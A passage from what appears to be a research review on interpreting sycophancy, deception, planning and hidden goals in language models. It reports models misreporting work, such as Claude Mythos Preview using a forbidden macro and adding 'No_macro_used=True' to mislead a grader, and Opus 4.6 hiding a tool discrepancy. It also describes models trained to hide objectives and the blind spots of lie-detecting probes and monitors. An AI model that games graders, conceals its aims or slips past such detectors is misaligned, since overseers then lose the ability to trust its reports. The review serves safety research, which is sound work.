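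In the invented example about the capital of Australia, a chatbot could agree with the user either because something suppressed "Canberra" or because something promoted "Sydney". Llama seems to have a version of each mechanism, with a stated opinion redirecting its search towards the user's answer and doubt alone suppressing its own answer. Someone who expected suppression in both cases, by analogy with IOI, would have been wrong about the first. The evidence for suppression in the second case is weaker, because a head can carry an answer without lowering its score. Gemma gave way to "Are you sure?" on only 12 questions, too few for the researchers to study its heads.

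Chen and colleagues also checked whether opinion heads are just induction heads, using the standard test on repeated random tokens. Seven heads in Llama passed, but none was among the top ten opinion heads. Half of this test is weak evidence here, because it measures whether a head directly raises the score of the right token, and opinion heads act before the answer is in a form that affects the scores. The third row of the table is better evidence. When the user wrote "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of "hydrogen", there was no shared word to copy, yet mostly the same heads carried the opinion.

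Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were already among the top ten in the base version of Llama, before the post-training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Post-training raised the average effect of the ten strongest from 0.051 to 0.116 and left the heads that retrieve answers almost unchanged. So it seems to have amplified an existing tendency to use stated opinions.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also uses probes and steering to trace switches from correct to incorrect answers to a small number of heads. According to Chen and colleagues, that work studied cases where the user doubts an answer without suggesting another, so the heads it found may not be opinion heads. A search for sycophancy heads can find different heads depending on what the user says. All these experiments use questions with a known answer, and nobody has shown that the same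 heads matter when a model praises a bad poem.

### Probes that detect lies

Researchers studying deception have concentrated on detecting it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. As *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes, they then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as the insider-trading simulation. This extrapolates from lies that are easy to produce to lies that matter more.

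Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far probes carry over from one kind of falsehood to another in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others and on some existing tests for deception. But on sycophantic lies, where the model abandoned its own answer to match that of a user who claimed to have a PhD, the AUROC was only about 0.55. AUROC, the usual measure for probes, is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.55 is barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

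A probe trained on all the types of lies together, including sycophantic ones, did well on every type. The model therefore contains a direction that identifies lies of all these types, but training on ordinary falsehoods doesn't find it. The result also makes it unlikely that linear probes fail on sycophancy just because they are too simple. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) investigates that possibility for a wider range of lies by comparing linear probes with more complex probes.

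Ying and colleagues found that they could predict how well a probe would transfer to a new kind of lie by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new kind. Their similarity measure, which gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary more, explained 98% of the variation in AUROC. But calculating it requires activations from the new kind of lie as well as a probe trained on them, so developers can use it to explain why a probe failed to transfer, but not to predict whether the probe will catch a kind of deception that nobody has recorded.

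Post-training also changed the geometry. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the five types of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the score fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.59 in the chat version. Together with the results on opinion heads, this suggests that post-training affects how models represent and act on a user's opinion more than it affects how they retrieve facts. A probe's score on a base model could therefore be a misleading guide to how well it would work on the chat version.

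Ying and colleagues also tried to steer the smaller Llama using the directions they had found, and measured the change in log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer) on factual questions. Directions specific to one type of statement changed this by +0.05 on average, which makes the right answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction changed it by −0.07, so the direction that best detected lies in general made the answers slightly worse. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* likewise found that success at detecting deception does not guarantee success at controlling it.

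Some strong transfer results may reflect the prompts more than lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography in a 1.5-billion-parameter model perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies used the same template, so, as the paper acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the template. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Using the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but this larger figure depends on choosing the probes after seeing the results.

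### False alarms

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector, because serious deception is presumably rare and a developer can investigate only so many alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on AI agents that use tools under pressure. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained a falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%.

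Suppose an agent takes 10,000 turns, and ten of them contain a falsification. Treating the detection rates as if they applied to single turns gives:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Falsifications caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 200 | 5 or 6 |
| 1% | about 100 | about 2 |

Halving the false alarms reduces the number of falsifications caught by two thirds. At either threshold, people checking the alarms would review dozens of innocent turns for every falsification. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% of cases at the 2% threshold.

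The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the probe was applied to the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what the agents had done. The probe therefore responds to signs of deception that GLM-4.7-Flash can represent from those records. This could be very useful in an audit, but it provides no evidence about whether Gemini internally represented its own deception. This kind of probe might entirely miss a strategic deceiver that left no suspicious signs in the record.

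### Deciding which examples are lies

All these detection rates depend on the examples being labelled correctly. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that many of the labels for strategic deception are doubtful.

A probe that works on some deception tests may be detecting a model playing a dishonest character, with no intention of misleading the real user. A prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a facility that has been breached. When the president asks whether everything is secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro says that it is, and MASK would count this as dishonest. But Gemini also describes the agent snapping to attention and speaking in a steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. The insider-trading simulation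 has the same problem, because it tells the model to be a trading bot called Alpha.

A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty persuading it otherwise, although it readily dropped the characters it played in MASK. If Gemini then says that it is Qwen, the statement is false but may not be a lie. In another test, a user claimed to be building a biological weapon and demanded a one-letter answer to a question about viruses. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

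Researchers have tried to avoid these problems in several ways. Liars' Bench, a set of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), covers lying in general, defined as a model stating something it believes to be false. This avoids questions about intent, but researchers must still establish what the model believes. Other researchers use the model's written reasoning as evidence of intent. That works for current models that write out their plans, but a detector tested only on these cases might recognise words about deceiving people and miss a model that plans without writing anything down. Training a model to lie gives researchers more examples but leaves the same doubts about what the model believes and intends.

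Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently check whether it does. This is the extrapolator's circle again, because showing that simple lies are a good guide to strategic deception requires clear examples of strategic deception.

Sycophantic agreement is much easier to label than strategic deception, because researchers can compare the model's answers with and without the user's opinion. Smith and colleagues argue that developers can measure and reduce sycophancy by observing behaviour, without a detector that looks inside the model. Strategic deception might evade behavioural tests. Yet the most detailed mechanisms in this area concern sycophantic agreement, as we would expect if tractability bias affects safety research too.

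### An autoencoder that writes in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction more accurate:

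fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the first copy could have invented a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the second copy was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions still contain many false details. For example, one about a text on Korean history named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur at several tokens, but the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they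 could not check claims about what the model is thinking in the same way.

For that reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked several findings by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite an instruction to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" from the original problem outcompeted features for "ends in 92" from the tool. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

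In the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro, though its instructions forbade it, and added a variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its code. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though the model had written nothing about this. To study such reasoning in Opus 4.6, the researchers went back to a very simple task. They asked the model for a random odd number but told it in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

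The researchers took the autoencoder's description of this prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the second copy and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Opus's activations at one token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector of the same kind had less effect. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the researchers call Opus's behaviour on this prompt brittle, and choosing a number is very different from misleading a grader about code.

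### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave well in a test and differently elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and, in the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, wrote nothing about suspecting a test. However, the autoencoder's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

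There is no direct way to confirm what the model believed, so the researchers made three comparisons in which its suspicion ought to change. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any one of them referred to a test. This could easily have produced false positives. If each description had just a 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware. That makes the comparison with ordinary use essential:

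- **Tests and ordinary use.** The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test.
- **Steering.** The researchers calculated a direction from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was in a test and a similar prompt that did not. Adding it increased measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness.
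- **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote the prompts for 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in each, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is less independent than it looks, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads. An autoencoder that only detected the added direction would also pass this check. However, in three alignment tests, subtracting the direction also made the model less likely to write that it suspected a test, so the direction affected more than the autoencoder. The other two comparisons don't have this weakness, but they could partly reflect the format of the questions, since a model can recognize an exam question without drawing any conclusion about who is watching.

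The percentages can't be used to estimate how often the model suspects a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare evaluations or conditions. In the blackmail evaluation, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a very long response.

They also tried activation oracles, models that answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of a test. These were difficult to use, and rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response concerning electronic locks, confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A question also suggests an answer, and an oracle can build a plausible story around it, whereas the autoencoder gets no such hint. The researchers used a simple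 training recipe with one narrow dataset, so better-trained oracles might do better.

### What carried over from the canonical tasks

Research methods clearly carried over from canonical tasks. Chen and colleagues used patching and ablation much as researchers had on IOI, and they isolated what each head writes to the residual stream with an approach that Elhage and colleagues had developed on tiny attention-only transformers. But Chen and colleagues trace patching to earlier studies of gender bias and factual recall, so researchers would probably have had the method without IOI.

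The idea of concept directions also carried over. Researchers found usable directions for agreement, praise, lying and evaluation awareness in many models, but a direction found on one kind of example often failed on another. Researchers therefore have reason to look for a direction, but they still have to find it using examples of the behaviour they are studying. The idea draws little on the work on induction heads or the IOI circuit, which researchers described mainly in terms of attention heads.

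Named circuits have contributed much less, with some partial exceptions. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling "BOMB" from the first letters of several words, after which the model began to explain how to make one. Their graph attributes the next few words mainly to simple induction, copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal. In the rigged-tool case, the features for "ends in 91" closely resemble those Lindsey and colleagues found when the earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added two numbers. The heads that retrieve an answer in Llama copy information from one of several candidates to the end of the prompt, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do.

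In each of these cases, the familiar mechanism does routine work such as copying a word, adding numbers or fetching an answer. It doesn't determine whether the model gives in to the user or conceals what the tool returned. The opinion heads are closer to that decision. Knowing about induction heads helped Chen and colleagues study them mainly because it gave them an alternative explanation to rule out.

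The heads that respond to "Are you sure?" are the best candidates for a stronger exception, since they seem to suppress an answer much as the S-inhibition heads in IOI suppress a name. Nobody appears to have tested whether the two sets of heads are the same. This would be fairly easy to test in Llama-3.1-8B, which can do IOI reasonably well. Researchers could remove the "Are you sure?" heads and see whether the model starts choosing the repeated name in IOI.

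## What has been found about planning and goals

Sycophancy can show in a single answer, but a goal shows only in how a system acts over many steps. Researchers have mostly approached goals by looking for plans inside networks, and their experiments bear on three different things:

- **Representing an outcome.** The activations contain information about something that happens later. A probe can show this.
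- **Planning towards it.** The representation also shapes the steps in between. To show this, researchers have to change it and see whether both the steps and the outcome change.
- **Having a persistent goal.** The system pursues the same outcome in different situations and works around obstacles. An intervention on one prompt can't show this.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why a probe isn't enough to show that a model plans. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict the 6 from the activations at 0, even though the model needs no plan to produce it. A persistent goal doesn't require planning either. A thermostat returns a room to the same temperature after every disturbance without working anything out in advance.

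### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that finds cheese in mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by rewarding it for reaching the cheese, which was always in a small area at the top right during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, a goal nobody had intended.

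In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances alone predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. This distance seemed to matter even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although an efficient route depends only on the steps.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of values. In 11 of these channels, high values followed the position of the cheese. Replacing these 11 channels with their values from another maze changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value also often made the network go to the matching part of the maze.

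To measure how well this worked, they took the direct route to each square and averaged the probabilities of the moves along it:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Editing one channel gave a mean score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the chance of making all ten correctly would be about 1%. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

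It isn't clear that these edits change the network's goal, since they may only change where it registers the cheese. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it did not make the network seek cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not reduce the attraction. The experiments also did not test whether the network works out a route in advance.

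### Plans in a box-pushing game

The evidence of planning is much better in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays it on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The network has a memory that carries over between moves and is laid out as a grid matching the board, but it has no built-in simulator for predicting the results of its moves.

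The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they changed when the way was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

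The researchers then designed levels with a short route, which the player normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the player solved the level by the long route. Each type had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. As a control, the researchers used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

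| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, control | Box's route | Box's route, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely between repetitions, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The contrast is clearest for the box's route in layer 3, where the control almost never worked.

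In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the algorithm that a network uses to play Sokoban. Some channels store the direction a box will move if it reaches a given square. The weights between these channels extend a route forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form.

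This is planning in a full sense, because the network forms a route, revises it and then follows it. But Bush and colleagues changed only the route and did not try to give the network a different goal. It still put the boxes on the targets, as its training rewarded. They also had the advantage of knowing where a plan for each square was likely to be, because the network's memory, unlike a language model's activations, is laid out like the board.

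### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the second line to "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the features affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

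These interventions meet the requirements for planning, though only over the length of a line. Four later studies looked for the same kind of planning in open models, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model apparently improvised. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which required a "1" later in the line of code. Suppressing features for that "1" made the model close a bracket early, and the program failed its test.

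Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" when it should. Removing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely, while strengthening such features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models helped them write "an" correctly.

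The same models showed little planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could change the final rhyme to a chosen one about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the new words in the middle of the line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words did. Most of the computation for the rhyme happened near the end of the second line, when features marking the approaching line end caused the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

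Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe planning as universal after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line. They then deleted the first line and the rhyming word at the end of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the models had chosen the earlier words in the second line to lead up to it.

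Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But when they replaced the activations there with those from a line with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of samples at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The others, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect in Gemma-3-27B, although this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts.

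Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing its activations is similar to changing the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should respond, whether or not it plans. The gap-filling test is better evidence of planning, but a model could pass it by preparing only the last few words. For example, "Bathed in golden" leaves few likely endings besides "light". Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in the larger Qwen models that seem to prepare short phrases like this.

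Many models probably prepare a rhyme a few words ahead. Claude stores the rhyme at the line break, but among other models there is evidence of this only for Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, which Maar and colleagues could also steer at that point. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the much larger Llama model did not store the rhyme there.

The mechanism also varies between tasks within one model. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads carried most of the information about the rhyme, but the heads that transfer rhymes contributed little when the model planned answers to questions. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that matter most in training. Knowing how a model plans rhymes may therefore reveal little about how it plans in other tasks.

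### Goals that come from the prompt

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying goals in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of two to four operations to program, such as checking a list for palindromes, and found 122 attention heads whose outputs represent the next operation. They inserted these outputs into a separate run in which the model had to say what operation was coming. Its description matched the code it later wrote in about 60% of cases when the outputs came from the end of the previous line, and in over 90% when they came from the indentation just before the new code.

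The same outputs also made the model carry out the operation in a different programming language in up to 96% of cases. The representation therefore specifies the operation without fixing how the model carries it out, which the rhyme experiments did not test. These figures are somewhat inflated because the language model judging the results also gave credit for partial matches.

The representation remained recognisable while the model wrote the code for each operation. This is puzzling because a transformer can't carry a state forward indefinitely. An attention head reads what earlier layers computed at other positions, so information moves up at least one layer each time it passes to a later token, and the number of layers limits how many times it can be passed on. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading its instructions, compares them with the code so far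 and does what remains. As evidence, they redirected the model halfway through an operation by changing what the heads read from the instructions.

Blocking the 122 heads from reading the task had little effect, but blocking 250 sharply reduced performance. Other heads can evidently take over from the 122, as the backup heads do in IOI. The researchers also note that models of this size do not robustly persist when they meet an obstacle. They found a representation that lasts through a short task, not a goal that survives in different situations.

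If this account is right, an aim that users did not set would probably have to come from the weights or from something the model had written earlier, because the prompt would contain no statement of the aim to reread. The heads that look up a user's list might not be involved.

### A web agent that uses missing buttons

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Researchers have had some success with probes on agents in simple simulated worlds. In *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), probes on a fine-tuned Llama model could detect whether individual steps were succeeding. Arghal and colleagues found a rough map of the grid world in their agent's activations, including the positions of the agent and its destination. When the agent reasoned in writing before it moved, its activations came to contain less information about the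 map and more about the next move.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic case, in which Qwen2.5-7B carried out tasks on live websites with up to ten actions per task. The model received a list of the available actions at each step, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a particular car, it tried to type in a search box that was not among the options. The researchers think the model often commits to a strategy, such as searching, that the page doesn't support.

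A probe applied before the model had written anything predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the errors and turned 7% of the valid actions into errors. Steering every action this way would reduce the error rate from about 33% to 10%, although an available action can still be useless for the task. The probe might have learned to recognise pages where errors are likely, rather than the model's decision to make one. Steering was much less effective when the same actions appeared as a numbered list instead of JSON.

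Attempts to find the responsible components had little success. The best combination of attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9% of the errors and made 2.4% of the valid actions invalid. Another combination made 27.6% of the valid actions invalid.

Aghzal and colleagues identify several reasons why methods designed to explain one token work poorly on web agents. Patching needs matched prompts, but two steps on the web differ in the page, the task and the history of earlier actions. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen, but this produced an error only 38% of the time. The deletion also sent the agent to a different page, so the two runs were no longer comparable after one step.

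The relevant information can also be in more than one place. Corrupting the list of actions often changed the model's choice, but not when the model had used the same page element earlier and could copy it from its history. A researcher who tested only the list would reach different conclusions on different steps.

If a model works out its next subgoal again at every token, an edit at one token may have no lasting effect. Bush and colleagues repeated part of their intervention at every move, whereas Lindsey and colleagues could edit Claude's plan at the line break because later tokens depended on it. In a long task, researchers may not know whether there is a point where an edit would last. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing influences back from a direction that represents a whole action, such as making a particular suggestion, instead of from one token, but researchers would first have to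 find the right direction.

### From a couplet to an unwanted goal

These experiments show that a network trained only to predict the next word or to win a game can plan ahead. They are much weaker evidence that a frontier agent is pursuing an aim its users did not set, since the Sokoban network planned for the outcome its training rewarded and Claude planned a rhyme for a couplet the prompt asked for.

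The maze network is the best parallel to safety-relevant behaviour because it had a goal that nobody intended, which was to reach the corner. But researchers discovered that goal from the network's behaviour when they moved the cheese. When they examined its internals, they found channels for the cheese, the intended goal, but did not find a corresponding mechanism for the corner.

The negative results are not very reassuring either. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in the Qwen models and consider this relevant to scheming, in which a model secretly works towards its own goals. But planning increased with model size in their experiments, and the largest model they used for this analysis had 14 billion parameters. Also, an agent that can write notes to itself doesn't need to keep a long plan in its activations.

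To establish that an agent has an unwanted goal, researchers would have to show that the same aim affects its choices in unrelated tasks without any instruction to pursue it, and that the agent finds another way when its first attempt fails. Testing whether a method can detect such a goal requires models already known to have one, which is one reason to train models with hidden objectives.

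## Models trained to misbehave as test cases

Researchers can get a model they know is deceptive by training it to deceive. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argued that a model skilled at deceiving people would evade the methods meant to catch it, so researchers should start with models they have designed to deceive. They could then see which methods catch the deception and whether further training removes it.

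Training a model to misbehave gives researchers a behaviour that is relevant to safety, but an artificial one. The behaviour studied in IOI, a canonical task, arises from ordinary training but has little bearing on safety.

Hubinger and colleagues described four degrees of realism. In the least realistic, researchers train or prompt a model to do the thing they are worried about, which shows only that the model can do it. In the other three, from less to more realistic, the behaviour appears in a set-up that makes it especially likely, in ordinary training, or in training designed to prevent it. Only the more realistic cases give much evidence about how likely the behaviour is. They planned to give the model a lot of help at first and then gradually withdraw it.

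One reader objected in a comment on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that experiments involving any "spoonfeeding" reveal little about what a model would do without it. This is a good objection to using planted behaviour to predict natural behaviour. It matters less when testing a detection method, but then the planted behaviour needs to be about as hard to find as a natural one.

Like the animals injured to imitate Parkinson's disease, models trained to misbehave may show similar symptoms to the real cases but have a different cause. *On Model Organisms* (2026) also compares models with planted behaviour to animals with an induced disease, but notes that AI researchers have an advantage because, with enough money, they can rerun something close to a real training process, whereas biologists can't create a new species.

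### How researchers plant a behaviour

Researchers usually start with a finished chatbot and train it further. There are four main ways to do this:

- **Transcripts.** The model learns from example conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model reads invented articles or reports that describe the behaviour, and comes to act as they describe.
- **Preference training.** The model sees pairs of responses, one with the behaviour and one without, and learns to make the first more likely relative to the second. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
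- **Distillation.** A model that already has the behaviour, called the teacher, writes responses to many prompts. Another model, the student, learns from those responses.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained another version on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI system in which evaluators had supposedly observed the behaviour. They then used a system prompt to tell the second version that it was PRISM-4.

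The resulting models often confessed when asked about their behaviour, which would make them poor stand-ins for a model that hides it. The researchers therefore built an automated attacker to extract confessions and had another model rewrite them so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers and others with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. The models trained with KTO confessed less. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

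### An auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested human investigators on a model with a planted behaviour. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded.

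One technique was to inspect features from a sparse autoencoder for signs of the objective. The researchers had trained the model to hide its objective when it answered as the assistant, so another technique was to have it write the user's next message instead. They also removed the chat format and let the model continue plain text. In either case, the model might reveal something it had learned to withhold only as the assistant.

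The game showed that people can find a hidden objective without being told what to look for. But it involved only four teams and one model, and the same people couldn't repeat it once they knew the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents, and Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to their 56 models. Their agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

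The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most useful additional tool, which raised this to 58.0%, had a second model write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that use the model's internals did worse, although some helped with particular behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with better prompting.

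Steering the models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A confession is therefore weak evidence that a tool works unless researchers already know the model's actual faults.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then on rewritten confessions, but in only 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. Tools that read or change activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on both kinds of KTO model. A researcher who had built only the easier models could have concluded that interpretability tools generally help with audits.

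### Traces of the training data

Some planted behaviours are easy to find because the training leaves marks all over the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 planted-behaviour models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model, and the version from before the extra training, on the same 10,000 ordinary texts. For each of the first five tokens they calculated

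trace = average of (activation after the extra training − activation before it)

The trace usually revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers converted its trace into tokens, they got "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the trace to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about cat coffee.

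Minder and colleagues then gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5. With the traces and five questions to each trained model, the agent identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the traces did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the traces got specific details mostly right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

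The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring cakes. To test this in three models, they restored the original value of the activations along the direction of the trace, changing nothing else. All three became worse at predicting their training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the trace were a general bias, and the result for the third was unclear. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

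This is a problem for anyone who uses such models to test a method for finding deception. The method might succeed because it detects a constant bias towards one subject, and a model that became deceptive during broad training might have no such bias.

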